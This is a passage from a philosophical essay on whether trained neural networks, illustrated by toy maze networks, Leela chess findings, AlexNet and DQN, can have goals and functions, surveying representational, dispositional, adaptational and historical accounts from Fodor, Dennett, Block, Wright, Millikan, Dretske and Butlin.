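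Sandmann and colleagues tested whether Leela's training causes its last layers to discard the right answer in some puzzles. In 63.4% of these puzzles, the winning move still ranked first just before the network's last processing step. The researchers ran the search that generates training targets on these positions, and on average it put 93.1% of its visits on the winning move. The training objective would therefore have favored that move, but such positions probably never came up in training. The network likely learned a preference for safe moves from ordinary games and applies it in positions where it does harm.

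These findings make it hard to show that a large policy is fully amortized. If researchers edit an objective represented in the network even once and the network then acts to suit the new objective, they have refuted the claim. Failed edits and failed devaluation tests don't establish it, because both can also occur in networks that consult an objective. For a network with hundreds of millions of weights, the case for full amortization depends on how many kinds of internal objective researchers have looked for and whether their methods would have found one.

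## Accounts of goals that ignore history

Suppose researchers did establish that a policy was fully amortized. It might still have a goal, depending on what having a goal requires. Many philosophers and scientists think that only a system's present makeup and dispositions matter. On their accounts, a network's training history can be evidence about its goals but is no part of what makes them its goals. Three accounts of this kind give different verdicts on the maze networks:

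| What a goal requires | Maze habit | Maze planner |
|---|---|---|
| An internal representation of the goal that causes the behavior | Has no goal | Has a goal |
| A disposition to reach the goal from varied starts and after disturbance | Barely qualifies | Qualifies if it can track the cheese |
| A policy that would change if its actions had different effects | Qualifies only together with its training process | Qualifies if news of the change can reach its predictions |

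### Goals as representations

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held the strictest of these views, on which wanting something means standing in a certain relation to an internal representation of it. In Aydede's formulation in *Language of Thought Hypothesis*, each attitude, such as believing or desiring, has one relation R, and a subject has that attitude toward P exactly when it bears R to a representation that means P. Philosophers often picture these relations as boxes. The same representation of a mouse eating cheese would be a belief in the "belief box" and a desire in the "desire box", where a box stands for the way the rest of the system uses its contents.

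Chandler (2000) quotes Fodor's slogan, "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation", in *On Being Inexplicit*. Daniel Dennett, Fodor's main opponent on this point, defined explicit representation by three conditions: a physical structure in the right place carries the information, the structure belongs to a set of elements that have meanings, and the system has some mechanism for reading it. Chandler notes that philosophers generally want such a definition to exclude a neural network's connection weights.

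The maze habit therefore has no goal. Its weight of 4.53 makes it turn left, but nothing in the network uses that number as information about cheese or arms. The planner plausibly has a goal in Fodor's sense, because it has internal predictions of reward and uses them to pick an arm.

The best argument for Fodor's view is that it explains how the content of a goal can affect behavior. Fodor compared a symbol to a key, because a symbol's form can determine what it causes just as a key's shape determines which locks it opens. In a well-designed system, form corresponds to meaning, so a change in what the system represents changes what it does. Donald Davidson had argued in 1963 that only a causal account explains the connection between a person's reasons and actions. Someone may have two good reasons to leave a party but leave because of only one, and it is hard to say what makes that one the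 real reason unless it caused them to leave.

### The queen that comes out early

Dennett's counterexample was a chess program. A programmer said of it that "it thinks it should get its queen out early", although nothing in the program represented queens coming out or the early part of the game. Chandler thinks that "wants" would fit better than "thinks". With either verb, the remark would help an opponent prepare.

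Robert Cummins suggested that such a program might have one rule that favors moving less valuable pieces first and another that favors aggressive moves. Early in a game, the less valuable pieces have few aggressive moves, so the program tends to bring its queen out, even though neither rule is about doing so.

Fodor replied that people attribute beliefs and desires in many cases where there is no matching representation, but that these attributions are derivative. Similarly, people called many liquids "water" before chemists found that the important properties belonged to H₂O, and they still use the word loosely for impure samples. Fodor thought that explanations by belief and desire work because of the core cases, in which an internal state with the right content causes the behavior. In the chess example, Fodor and Cummins both thought that the program has a procedure for playing but no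 attitude toward its queen.

Fodor also worried about where attributions would stop if they didn't require a representation. The planets follow Kepler's laws, but nobody thinks they believe them. Chandler answers on Dennett's behalf that the planets' motion has no function, whereas a system can tacitly want the outcome that its behavior has the function of producing. For example, a fungus that traps and strangles roundworms would tacitly want to kill them. This excludes the planets, but it makes the attribution depend on a theory of function, and many such theories appeal to history. It may also exclude the chess program, because if Cummins is right about how the program works, early queen moves could be a side effect that its programmers never intended.

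Changing the position would help settle whether "wants its queen out early" explains the program's moves. If an opening gave the pawns many aggressive moves, Cummins's program would make those moves and leave its queen on its starting square, while a program that represented and pursued early queen development would still try to bring the queen out. The attribution is useful in ordinary games because the two programs usually behave alike there. It summarizes what the scoring rules tend to produce, but the rules are what cause the moves.

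That favors Fodor on this example, but it doesn't establish the general claim. Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, points out that critics of Fodor's realism already accept that people can't do without talk of beliefs and desires. The usefulness of such talk can't show that each attribution corresponds to an internal state. Dennett also asks what Fodor would make of someone who accepts internal states that have content and cause behavior but are too unlike beliefs and desires to vindicate common sense. The Sokoban network's path channels may be states of this kind. They represent, correctly or incorrectly, where a box will go, and they guide the moves, but they are not much like ordinary desires.

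### Goals as dispositions

In 1943, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed an account of purpose based on behavior. One of their examples was a torpedo that seeks its target using feedback, which means that it detects how far it is from its goal and corrects its course. Later writers, including the biologist Daniel McShea, describe goal-directed behavior in terms of persistence, the tendency to get back on course after a disturbance, and plasticity, the tendency to reach the same end from many starting points. Turner's definition of a reward optimizer is also dispositional, since it depends on which choices a system reliably makes.

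The maze habit has very little persistence or plasticity. A system with this habit can start anywhere in the stem and still end up in the left arm, but if someone moves it to the right arm after it turns, it cannot correct the error. In Tolman's plus-shaped maze, turning left would take it to opposite arms depending on where it started. A planner that locates the cheese and steers toward it would be more persistent and more plastic, but one that only compares two stored predictions at one junction is no better than the habit in either respect. On this account, only the range of situations in which a system reaches the end matters, not how it chooses its actions.

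The dispositional account is attractive because it applies to systems whose workings nobody understands. It also answers an old worry that explaining behavior by goals requires a future outcome to cause a present action. A disposition exists now, whether or not the outcome ever happens. Similarly, Tugby says in *Teleology* that a knife can have the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything.

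One objection is that too many things qualify as having goals. A ball released anywhere in a bowl settles at the bottom and returns there after a push. Some philosophers accept that a wide range of things qualify. Tugby, for example, thinks that houseplants and thermostats are arguably goal-directed, and that even the water cycle might be. But if a goal is only a state to which a system reliably returns, saying that a system has one adds little to a description of how it moves.

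The account can also be too strict, because a system may have a goal it never reaches. A planner with a false map of the maze could pursue the cheese and miss it every time. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach raised this kind of difficulty for behaviorism, the view that mental states are dispositions to behave. Someone who wants an ice cream cone will reach for one only if they know what it is, so the behavior a desire produces also depends on beliefs.

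### Passing the test with a lookup table

Persistence and plasticity don't require a system to represent its goal, as a simple program shows. A mouse in a five-by-five grid has to reach the northeast corner, and any other square may be blocked. The mouse can stand on any of 24 squares, and each of the remaining 23 is either open or blocked, so there are 24 × 2²³, or about 201 million, possible situations. An engineer could compute the best step for each one in advance and store the results. The mouse would then look up its situation before every step. It would reach the corner whenever a route existed, even if someone moved it or blocked its path halfway.

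This table is a fully amortized policy with high persistence and plasticity. No entry refers to the corner, and the table never compares routes. The dispositional account implies that the table has the goal of reaching the corner, while Fodor's view implies that it has no goal.

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, used a much larger table to argue against a dispositional account of intelligence, on which a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Block imagined programmers listing every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. Each time a judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next line. The machine would always reply sensibly, but Block thought it would have "the intelligence of a toaster",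 because it only retrieves what the programmers wrote.

Such a machine would be too large to build. Assuming, arbitrarily, 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and about 100 sentences in an hour, there would be 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that size doesn't matter if the account is supposed to state what intelligence is, because a claim about the concept has to hold in every possible case, including cases that nobody could build. This reply is weaker against someone who offers a dispositional test as a practical guide to real systems. Even then, the size objection doesn't apply to the five-by-five maze table, which would fit on an ordinary laptop.

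Under an amendment Dennett proposed, a system is intelligent if it responds sensibly while avoiding an explosion in the amount of search it has to do. Block answered that this concedes the main point, because it makes intelligence depend partly on how the system produces its responses. The amendment might also be insufficient. A computer could imitate a person without a table of conversations by calculating how every particle in the person's body would move. Block argued, more tentatively, that this computer would not be intelligent.

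Block's conclusion concerns intelligence, and having a goal may require less. A defender of the dispositional account could agree that the maze table is unintelligent and still say that it has a goal, just as a thermostat might have one. The example still shows that behavior alone can't reveal whether a goal has any causal role inside a system. Two systems could make the same move in every situation, one by calculating routes to the corner and the other by looking up each move in a table.

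Trained networks also differ from Block's conversation machine, whose replies are only echoes. Block compares the machine to a player who takes on two grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves to the other. The largest network that Ruoss and colleagues trained to copy Stockfish did more than echo it, because the network learned to compute good estimates for positions outside its training data. Block attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to the poverty of its processing, and that criticism doesn't automatically apply to an amortized network. However, a network can process a position in a complicated way without representing the objective it was trained on.

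### Goals as adaptation

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose instead that a system is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. They contrast a firm that sets its price to maximize profit with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, but the rock would not change if the pipe were wider. An account that considers only what a system actually does could wrongly conclude that the rock has the goal of blocking the pipe.

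Their main example is a mouse on an icy row of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right. It moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. If the two probabilities for the cheese are swapped, left becomes the better choice. Left also becomes better if the ice gets so slippery that the mouse moves opposite to its choice three times out of four. A mouse that adapts to such changes meets the criterion.

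Further changes can show what the mouse is pursuing. Suppose the experimenters arrange for it to get the cheese equally often wherever it ends up. It then has no reason to adjust to the ice, so its position mattered to it only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into a procedure that identifies decisions and the outcomes they serve. They prove that the procedure is correct under several assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change.

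The mouse can adapt to a change only if it can learn of it. The experimenters can therefore make the change in every trial and wait until the mouse's behavior settles. An unannounced change in a single trial would show only what the existing policy does under unfamiliar conditions.

### Why a frozen habit needs its training process

The network with the frozen maze habit fails the test however long the experimenters wait. If they move the reward to the right arm, its weight stays at 4.53 and it keeps turning left. With updates switched on, the new rewards lower the weight until the network favors the right arm. So if the experimenters count the training program as part of the system, the system does adapt to the new effects of turning.

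Kenton and colleagues draw the same conclusion about thermostats. If a heater started to cool the room, an existing thermostat would go on operating it in the old way, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. The thermostat and its design process therefore form an agent together. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

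Freezing a network's weights doesn't always prevent it from adapting. The network that used its memory to find the rewarded arm within a few trials can still change its choices through its activations. A language model may adapt when its prompt describes a change. The maze planner meets the criterion if it can see that the cheese has moved, or if it can keep learning what each arm contains. But if its frozen weights fix the prediction for each arm and it receives no new information, it fails just as the habit does. So the criterion distinguishes systems by whether they can get information about changes, and planning makes a difference only if the plan can use that information.

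The main difficulty is deciding what belongs to the system. Kenton and colleagues accept that their conclusions depend on which variables a model includes. In one of their examples, an actor chooses actions on the advice of a critic, which predicts the reward for each action. A model that includes both parts has two agents. The actor tries to get a high score from the critic, and the critic tries to predict accurately. A coarser model that leaves out the critic's advice has one agent, which pursues reward. Both models can be correct, even though the same machinery has different goals in each.

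Adding the training process also means that the goal belongs to the combined system rather than to the network alone. The combined system may pursue the left arm because turning left earns reward, but an engineer can disconnect the training program without changing any turn the frozen network makes. It isn't clear why the combined system's goal should explain those turns. If the network has the goal only while the training program could still correct it, then deleting the program's code would remove the goal.

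Block's argument also applies to the adaptation criterion. If someone reversed the controls in the five-by-five maze, so that an attempt to go east moved the mouse west, the lookup table would keep giving the wrong directions. But an engineer could build a larger table with an entry for every sequence of moves and results, including corrected directions to follow after a step goes the wrong way. This table would adapt to the reversed controls, still without representing the corner.

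### The same dispositions from different histories

Two maze networks could each have a weight of 4.53, even if one got it through training that rewarded left turns and the other got it from a random number generator and was never trained. Both would turn left 98.9% of the time. They would respond the same way to every input, and they would change the same way if an engineer attached the same training program and rewards to each. All three accounts therefore apply to both networks in the same way.

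Yet the first network turns left rather than right because left turns earned reward, while the second does so because of a random draw. If "it turns left to get the reward" is true of the first network, it is hard to see how it could also be true of the second. The same problem arises with networks that engineers copy from a trained agent or train to imitate one.

Errors raise a related problem. Suppose a hardware fault changes the weight in both networks to −4.53, so that they almost always turn right. The first network seems to have malfunctioned, since it no longer does what training shaped it to do. In the second, one arbitrary weight has only been replaced by another. But neither network now has a disposition to turn left, and neither represents the left arm as a goal, so their present makeup provides no standard by which only one of them is failing. Tugby requires any good theory of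 function to distinguish a thing that malfunctions from one that never had the function.

A defender of the ahistorical accounts can reply that the standard belongs to the engineers, not the network. Block similarly holds that the conversation machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it. The two maze networks partly support this reply, because someone who knows the weight can predict either network's next turn equally well without knowing where the weight came from. Anyone who thinks only the trained network has a goal must therefore show how its past rewards help explain the turn itself, and not just the weight that produces it.

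## Accounts of function and goal that rest on history

Etiological accounts hold that what a thing is for depends on the history that explains why it is there. They can therefore distinguish the trained maze network from its random twin. Philosophers developed these accounts mainly for hearts, kidneys and other products of evolution. Anyone who applies them to a network has to say which kinds of history count, and how past events can explain what the network does now.

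### Wright's two formulas

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed a short analysis of function that most later accounts revise. The function of X is Z if

(a) X is there because it does Z, and

(b) Z is a consequence of X's being there.

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because hearts thump, so only pumping is the heart's function.

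Earlier philosophers, including Carl Hempel and Ernest Nagel, treated explanation as deduction, so they tried to infer that an animal has a heart from the fact that its blood circulates. The inference fails because an artificial pump could circulate the blood instead. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright with a looser view, on which an explanation only has to rule out some alternatives, and the context determines which ones. On this view, pumping can help explain why animals have hearts even though something else could have circulated the blood.

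Wright also distinguished a function from a lucky benefit. Suppose a loose screw falls into a machine and happens to complete a connection that the machine needs. The screw helps the machine work, but it isn't there because it makes the connection, so on Wright's analysis it has no function. Many earlier analyses defined a function as a contribution to some goal of the larger system, such as survival. Wright's analysis doesn't need to mention goals, because the reason for a thing's presence settles its function.

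Wright gave goal-directed behavior a separate, parallel formula. A system does B for the sake of G if

(i) B tends to bring about G, and

(ii) B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

Parts and traits have functions, while systems that act have goals. A heart's function is to pump blood, but the heart has no goal in pumping. In the maze network, the weight may have a function, and the left turn may be goal-directed behavior. Koons (1998) finds the same formula for behavior in Charles Taylor's 1964 work and classifies it as a causal account of purpose.

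### Applying the formula to the maze habit

The maze habit seems to satisfy both conditions. Turning left at the junction tends to bring a reward, and the network turns left because past rewards for left turns moved its weight from 0 to 4.53. On this reading, the network turns left for the sake of the reward, although nothing in it represents the reward.

The result depends on what "because" means. The formula is in the present tense, but the rewards that shaped the weight are in the past. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, argues that Wright's "because" is not historical when it applies to behavior, and that it describes a strong correlation between what a system is disposed to do and what tends to bring about the goal. The frozen habit shows no such correlation, because the left turns continue when the engineers move the reward to the right arm. The habit has the reward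 as a goal only if condition (ii) means that the rewards for earlier left turns produced the present one.

Even then, condition (i) causes a problem. If the engineers delete the code that gives out the reward, left turns no longer tend to bring rewards. By Wright's formula, the network's left turns would no longer count as being for the sake of the reward, although nothing inside the network had changed. A fully historical account avoids this problem by requiring only that the earlier turns brought rewards.

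Philosophers had the same dispute about trained animals. The psychologist B. F. Skinner studied operant behavior, which an animal repeats because of its past consequences, and called it "essentially the field of purpose". Ringen (1976), in *Explanation, Teleology, and Operant Behaviorism*, found that Taylor's analysis gives this claim limited support. Porpora, in *Operant Conditioning and Teleology*, replied that explanations by operant conditioning are not explanations by purpose, and that the principle of conditioning implicitly assumes a purposive capacity in the animal. The last objection doesn't apply to the maze network, because its learning rule only multiplies a reward by a gradient, and neither term contains a purpose.

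Nissen, in *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior*, objects to the formula, arguing that intentional human action does not originate in its consequences in the way Wright claims. Someone who walks to the kitchen for a beer goes because they believe there is beer in the fridge, so they would go even if the fridge were empty. If Nissen is right, a trained habit fits the historical version of the formula better than a deliberate action does, which is a strange result for an account of goals.

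### The leaking hose

The formula for functions also counts some effects that are not functions. In an example from *Wright on functions* (Boorse, 1976), a hose carrying chlorine gas breaks, and the escaping gas knocks out the scientist who was about to repair it. The break persists because it releases gas, and the release is a consequence of the break, so by Wright's analysis releasing gas is the break's function. Godfrey-Smith's version is a small rock in a fast stream that holds up a larger one and would wash away without the larger one's weight. Similarly, a software bug can persist because it disables the error report that would have exposed it.

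Millikan's account excludes these examples by requiring copying. Roughly, a thing has the "proper function" F if it is a copy of earlier things that did F, they did F partly because of the features it has copied, and it exists partly because they did F. A heart meets these conditions because the genes that build it spread when ancestral hearts pumped blood. The break in the hose is not a copy of earlier breaks that released gas.

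A new thing can also derive a proper function from the device that made it. For example, human infants have an evolved mechanism for learning to recognize people by their faces. When an infant learns to recognize a particular person, the new ability has the function of tracking that person, even though no ancestor met them.

Karen Neander defended a closely related view, the selected-effects theory, on which a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favored it. Critics objected that William Harvey could announce the function of the heart in 1616 without knowing about natural selection. Neander replied that the theory describes what biologists mean by "function" today. Millikan answers instead that the definition identifies what functions are, as chemistry identified what water is, and does not describe what anyone has in mind.

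Selection may favor a trait for different reasons at different times. If feathers first spread because they kept animals warm and selection later preserved them because they helped with flight, biologists asking about their function usually want the later reason. Godfrey-Smith therefore limits functions to the effects that maintained a trait during recent selection. Similarly, if engineers trained a maze network to turn right and later retrained it to turn left, the recent rewards would determine what its present weight is for.

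### Functions from learning

Requiring that functional traits be copied from earlier ones solves Boorse's problem but creates a difficulty with individual learning, because, as Godfrey-Smith points out, a habit that one animal learns in its own lifetime is not a copy of earlier habits. According to Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, Justin Garson raises the same objection about behavior acquired through operant conditioning. Derived functions help in some cases, such as face recognition, where the learning mechanism has a specific function. But Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, observes that a general mechanism gives very little guidance. Evolution gave classical conditioning only the function of tracking something useful, which doesn't settle what a particular new association is for.

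Garson (2016), in *A generalized selected effects theory of function*, drops the requirement of reproduction. A trait's function is instead the activity that helped its bearer reproduce more or last longer than others in a population. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, describes a population as individuals that affect each other's chances of persisting or reproducing. Under this condition, Boorse's leak has no function, because it did not outlast any rival leaks whose chances it affected.

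Shea explicitly names learning from feedback as a source of functions. An output has a stabilized function if a systematic process has stabilized it through evolution, through learning, or by helping an organism survive. In one of Shea's examples, people in an experiment learn to press the F key when they see a certain image because doing so earns points they can exchange for money. The points explain why they press the key, without our also having to explain why money motivates people. Shea calls the view a "very modern history" theory because a few minutes of learning can be enough to give an output a function.

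A function of this kind need not benefit the learner. A rat that learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain's reward centers acquires a new function, even though the habit does not help it survive. A single lucky success still doesn't create a function, because it does not stabilize anything in the required sense.

The maze habit easily fits this part of Shea's account, since a regular process of reward made left turns more likely. But Shea's theory of mental content uses a stricter notion, the task function, which also requires the system to bring about the outcome robustly across varied conditions. The habit has little persistence or plasticity, so the case for giving it a task function is weak. The case would be much stronger for a planner that tracks the cheese and was rewarded for reaching it.

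John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter proposed a forward-looking account, in which a trait's functions depend on its present tendency to succeed under selection, whatever happened in the past. Shea raises two objections to relying on future success. First, almost any outcome would help an organism survive in some circumstances, so the account would assign far too many functions. Second, past reinforcement can cause a system to produce an output today, but the likelihood of future reinforcement can't.

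### Functions as causal roles

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, rejects Wright's assumption that a thing's function explains why it is there. For Cummins, a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. Saying that the heart pumps blood helps explain how the body circulates blood, but not why the body has a heart.

Cummins argues that when people try to explain why a thing is present by what it does, they usually cite something causally irrelevant to its presence. Artifacts are an exception. The upright part of a sundial is there because somebody believed it would cast a useful shadow. But suppose a piece of stone fell into a mosaic when an ancient building collapsed, and local people have told the time by its shadow ever since. The stone has a function, but its shadow doesn't explain how it got there.

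This criticism works against explaining a thing by its own present effects. The reward for today's left turn can't have produced the weight behind that turn, but rewards for earlier left turns did produce it, and nobody had to choose the value 4.53. So in trained habits, past effects explain why a thing is present even though no designer intended that particular thing.

If a hardware fault changes the trained network's weight to −4.53, Cummins's account gives no standard by which the network fails. Before the fault, the weight contributed to the network's capacity to reach the left arm. Afterward it contributes to a capacity to reach the right arm, and the analysis describes either state equally well. In Cummins's sense, a part has a function only while it can perform it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) illustrates this with a heart that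 can no longer circulate enough blood because it has a hole in it. On the causal-role view, such a heart lacks the function of circulating enough blood. Cummins accepts this and denies that a theory of function has to explain malfunction.

Millikan thinks that a thing can keep its function even when it cannot perform it. A can opener that won't open cans is still a can opener, and a diseased heart still has the function of circulating blood. Etiological accounts can explain this because they base a heart's function on what earlier hearts did, which a later fault cannot change. They imply that the trained network malfunctions at −4.53 and that the randomly generated one does not.

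Godfrey-Smith replies that Cummins's framework allows a limited notion of malfunction. A part malfunctions if it can't do what other parts of its type do when they contribute to the capacity being explained. Engineers could apply this by comparing the faulty network with a thousand working copies. But they would first need to know which copies set the standard, and the majority may not be a good guide. As Millikan notes, most mating displays may fail to attract a mate, even though their function is to attract one.

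Millikan and Godfrey-Smith both conclude that there are two legitimate notions of function. One uses the weight's history to explain why the network has it, and the other uses the weight's role in the present system to explain how the network reaches the left arm. In the working maze network, both notions can give the weight the same function, which is to make the network turn left, but after the fault only the historical notion still does.

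### Dretske's answer to the screening-off objection

History may provide a standard for malfunction without explaining behavior. It could determine what to call the weight without helping to explain the turn. This is the hardest objection to the etiological view of goals, because knowing the past rewards wouldn't help someone who already knows the weights and the input predict the next turn.

The philosopher Fred Dretske addressed a related problem about people in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). If nerve impulses fully account for the movements of someone's legs, it is unclear what remains for their beliefs and desires to explain. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) describes Dretske's solution, which starts by defining behavior. If an experimenter pushes a rat's paw onto a lever, the rat hasn't pressed the lever. The movement is part of the rat's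 behavior only if something inside the rat causes it. Dretske therefore identifies behavior with the process in which an internal state C causes a movement M.

Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, distinguishes triggering causes, which are events that an effect regularly follows, from structuring causes, which make a triggering cause produce the effect it does. For instance, moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, and the hardware and programming are why moving the mouse has that result.

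Lockery and Stich give the example of a garage door that opens by itself as the day gets warmer. The heat bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the motor. This explains why the door opened when it did, but not why anyone connected a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps the owner wanted to cool the house, let the dog out, or play a joke.

Dretske then needs a structuring cause that involves meaning but no designer, and finds one in learning. A state indicates a condition if it reliably occurs with that condition, as a wide tree ring indicates a year of strong growth. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a lever, but only while a light is on. A state C occurs in the rat's brain when the light is on. At first C has no effect on pressing, but with training it comes to cause the pressing movement M. A state that indicated something else, such as a noise in the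 next room, would not have come to cause M, because pressing during the noise didn't reliably bring food.

Through learning, C has then come to cause M because of what C indicates. Dretske says that C thereby acquires the function of indicating the light, and so represents it. C can now also misrepresent the light, since a thing can fail to perform its function. Ludwig (1993) explains in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* that Dretske identifies a basic desire for some result, here the food, with a tendency for that result to build links like the one from C to M.

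The rat pressed the lever when it did because the light came on. Its internal state produces pressing, and not some other movement, because pressing brought food when the light was on. Dretske holds that explanations by reasons are of the second kind, so they don't compete with an account of the nerve impulses that triggered the movement.

In the maze, C is the activity that the image of the junction produces in the network, and M is the left turn. The image triggers the turn, and the past rewards are a structuring cause of the link between them. This removes the apparent conflict with screening off, because the weights are the link that the structuring question is about, and holding them fixed takes for granted what needs explaining.

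Lockery and Stich compared Dretske's sketch of learning with what neurobiologists then knew about conditioning, most of which came from studying simpler forms than lever-pressing. They found that the two matched well. They doubted that the sketch would explain human beliefs, but thought it identified a kind of representation useful in the study of animals.

### Explaining the wiring or the act

Many critics thought that Dretske had answered the wrong question. *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (Figdor, 2003) describes the complaint that Dretske explains why one type of state causes one type of movement, when people wanted to know what role meaning plays in each individual act. In the maze example, if someone asks why the network turned left on trial 5,000, Dretske's account instead explains how it came to be a network that turns left.

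Figdor's own reply extends Dretske's metaphysics of behavior to mental states, so that they play a part in individual acts. This may help with states that already represent something. It can't help with the reward in the maze habit, because no state of the network represents the reward on trial 5,000.

A simpler reply does help. Ludwig notes that a structuring cause also contributes to the individual effect, by causing a condition that the effect needs. The left turn on trial 5,000 needed a large positive weight, and the rewards produced one near 4.53. An event can be screened off from an effect and still cause it. Lighting a fuse causes the explosion, even though someone who knew the exact state of the fuse a second before the blast would learn nothing more about whether it would explode from hearing who had lit it.

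Whether such a cause is worth citing depends on which alternatives the explanation should rule out, as in the looser idea of explanation that Godfrey-Smith finds in Wright. The critics are right that past rewards don't explain why the network turned at that moment and not earlier. But past rewards do explain why it turned left and not right, which is also a fact about the individual act.

Ludwig raises a different worry about history. If you became convinced that someone had existed for exactly five minutes, you could still explain their actions by their reasons, although they would have almost no learning history. This suggests that people who ask for a reason are not asking about the past. The point is persuasive for people, and it would also apply to the maze planner, whose present prediction of reward explains its choice however that prediction arose. But the habit involves no present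 estimate of reward, so if the reward explains its turns at all, it does so through the habit's history.

Ludwig also points out that one belief can lead to many kinds of behavior. If you believe that someone has insulted you, you may return the insult, plot revenge or do nothing, depending on what else you believe and want. If learning had recruited that belief to cause one movement, that history would not explain the others. This problem doesn't arise for the maze habit, which has only one link. But in a large network, one internal state can affect thousands of outputs, some of which never occurred in training. The rewards explain those new outputs less directly, through whatever general way of computing answers they helped to build.

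Dretske could say that learning recruits a state for a role among other states, not for one movement. Ludwig doubts that simple reinforcement could do this, because it responds to a movement's consequences, not to how a state's content should combine with other states' contents. Gradient training is less limited than the rat's learning, which changes a single link, because each update adjusts many connections and can change how states combine. This shows how rewards could shape a complex role, but not that the role depends on what the states mean.

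### Whether meanings are the structuring causes

Another objection is that the function comes too late to create the causal link between C and the movement. In Dretske's account, C gets the function of indicating the light by coming to cause the movement, so the link must already exist. Ludwig concludes that C's earlier indication of the light created the link, and that meaning did not contribute.

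Dretske answered in discussion that meanings can still be explanatory because they point to the causally relevant facts. Citing what C means directs attention to what C indicated while the rat was learning. Ludwig finds this unsatisfying because one could cite the past indication directly, and because pointing to a cause does not make the meaning itself a cause.

Hofmann and Schulte (2014) take the criticism further in *The structuring causes of behavior*. They argue that treating facts about meaning as structuring causes would force Dretske to distinguish meanings far more finely than seems reasonable. Even then, they argue, facts about information, such as the fact that C indicated the light, would be better candidates. They reject those too, and conclude that the real structuring causes are facts of co-instantiation, meaning that certain features occurred together on particular occasions.

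The way training updates are computed supports this last step. Suppose C responds to a flicker in the lighting, and by coincidence the lights flickered whenever the simulated mouse reached the junction during training. C would not indicate the junction in Dretske's sense, because nothing makes the flicker and the junction go together reliably. The updates would still link C to the left turn as strongly as if C did indicate the junction. Each update uses only the activations, action and reward from an episode that took place, so a reliable connection affects training only through the episodes it produces.

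This is a serious problem for Dretske's larger aim, which was to show that the meaning of a state helps cause behavior. It is less of a problem for the claim that past rewards help explain the maze habit. The weight rose because rewards followed left turns at the junction, and Hofmann and Schulte's argument does not challenge facts of that kind.

The pointer reply also works better for a habit's function than for a person's reasons. "The habit is there to earn reward" is short for "earlier left turns brought rewards, and these rewards built the habit." It adds no cause to the list of updates. But nobody could read that list for a large network, and engineers who want a different policy can use a statement of what the rewarded actions had in common to decide which rewards to change.

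### What "operative" can mean for a habit

If an operative goal is one that helps causally explain what a system does, the reward can be operative in the maze habit in a historical sense. Past rewards caused the link that produces each left turn, and different rewards would have caused a different link. A structuring cause isn't enough to make a goal operative in this sense, because a garage door wired up as a joke has one, and so does the untrained network, whose weight came from a random draw. In the trained network, the consequences of earlier left turns produced the disposition to make more of them. Wright's formula, read historically, describes this kind of origin.

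Reward is operative in a stronger sense in the planner, because changing the planner's predicted rewards changes its next turn. "It turns left to get the reward" can therefore be true of both networks but still mislead someone into expecting the habit network to follow the reward to the other arm.

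## Whether training gives a network functions and goals

Past rewards help explain the maze habit because they produced the link that causes every left turn. But engineers train some networks by reward and others on labeled examples, and they also copy finished networks from one computer to another and average the weights of two networks to make a third. Anyone who thinks a network's history gives it goals has to say which of these histories do so and which give it only functions.

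### Butlin's two conditions

Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that reinforcement learning can give a network goals, while supervised learning, in which the training data supply the right answers, gives it only functions. A heart, for example, has a function that it can perform well or badly, but it isn't an agent and doesn't pursue goals.

Butlin starts from Dretske's theory that action depends on a learned link between an internal state and a movement. The image classifier AlexNet (2012) seems to have such links. It sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, and during training the software compares its answer for each picture with the correct label and adjusts the weights. A pattern of activity comes to produce the answer "panda" partly because it occurs with pictures of pandas. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's criteria for agency. (Dretske held in 1993 that genuine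 artificial intelligence was impossible, because nothing artificial could be a product of learning.) Butlin concludes that the criteria are too weak, because AlexNet has no goal in classifying pictures.

Butlin contrasts AlexNet with DQN, a 2015 network that learned to play Atari video games by Q-learning. Unlike AlexNet, whose answers don't affect which picture it sees next, DQN makes moves that change what appears on the screen. Its only feedback is the change in the score, so it isn't shown the best move. Q-learning passes credit for a reward back to the moves that led to it, so DQN can come to prefer a move that earns nothing immediately but can lead to a high score. DQN then makes that move because of what it makes possible later, which Butlin calls instrumental behavior.

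On this account, a system is an agent, and so has goals, if and only if it meets two conditions:

(i) It responds to some inputs in particular ways because of a process that includes learning.

(ii) That process is sensitive to instrumental value. Information about how outputs affect later inputs influences the process, and its function is to promote some form of feedback, such as reward, over whole episodes.

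AlexNet fails condition (ii). If engineers program a robot to take an efficient route through a known maze, its steps prepare for later ones, but the robot fails condition (i) because it never learned those steps.

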